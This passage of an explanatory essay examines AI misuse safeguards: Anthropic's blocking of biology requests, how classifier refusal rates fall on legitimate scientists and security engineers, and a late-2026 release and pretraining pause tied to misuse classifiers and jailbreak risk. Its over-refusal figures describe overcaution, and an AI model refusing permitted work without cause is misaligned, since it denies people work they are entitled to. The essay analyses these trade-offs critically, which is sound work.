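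Exposure had some value in these cases because Anthropic shared what it learned with governments and other companies. It is harder to tell how much harm the bans prevented. The Russian campaign that OpenAI banned seems to have reached only small audiences, but that might have been because its material was unpersuasive. To measure deterrence, a company would have to record how many suspicious users stopped after it introduced a new safeguard, then find out whether they had moved to another service.

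### What legitimate users pay

The biology cases in Anthropic's report show how hard it can be to tell whether a refusal prevented harm. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant harm. In one case, a user asked for help with a grant application for research into changing the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, and Anthropic blocked the request. Such research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told *The New York Times* that the company didn't know whether anyone intended to turn the research into a weapon.

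Anthropic has since tightened its rules. Its older models had lighter safeguards, aimed mostly at stopping novices from recreating known biological weapons. Ortutay reports that newer models such as Fable 5 restrict a wide range of biology questions whose answers have both peaceful and harmful uses. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected that companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

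Average refusal rates can hide how heavily a classifier affects some legitimate users. Anthropic's latest published classifier system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which would be 5,000 refusals in 10 million exchanges. If 100 of the refused exchanges were real attempts at misuse, the other 4,900 refusals would affect legitimate users. If those users were mainly a group of 2,000 biologists, each would get two or three refusals on average, while most other customers would never notice the system.

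Mistakenly refusing some legitimate requests may be reasonable to prevent a biological attack, since one success could do enormous damage and a delayed biologist can usually find the information elsewhere. It is harder to justify in cybersecurity, where a refusal might stop an engineer from fixing a weakness before a criminal finds it. Anthropic has a programme that verifies security professionals so that they can continue to use its models for defensive work. Verification should reduce mistaken refusals, but it takes time, requires people to identify themselves and makes a verified account more valuable to steal.

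Clymer and colleagues warn that very cautious risk estimates can also burden companies unnecessarily. A company that assumes the worst about every input could block much useful work to prevent attacks that nobody was planning. But the people harmed by weak safeguards may not be customers, so a company that listens only to its users' complaints will probably make its safeguards too weak.

### Anthropic's release pause

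On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which delayed some launches. He wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported the pause.

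The same essay announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This delay is intended to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and is separate from the release pause, which depends on the classifiers. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the training delay. Amodei said it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

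The decision makes sense if a more capable model would do more harm once someone had jailbroken it. In the earlier example, 20 persistent attackers, each with a 2% chance of causing an incident, produced 0.40 expected incidents. If a new model doubled that chance to 4%, the expected number would be 0.80, more than the 0.68 from the old model with its ten-minute jailbreak. A company in that position would need much better safeguards just to keep the risk the same.

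According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had previously held back a model, Mythos, for four months. The latest pause is stronger evidence of Anthropic's intentions than a written policy would be, because Amodei called such delays costly. But it doesn't show how weak the classifiers were, and outsiders would need Anthropic's standard and its test results to judge whether the pause was long enough.

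The most recent report, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 3 December 2026), adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to safety-related projects. The training delay does not affect the models already on sale. Nearly all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so better classifiers for future releases will do little to reduce that kind of misuse unless Anthropic also adds them to its current models.
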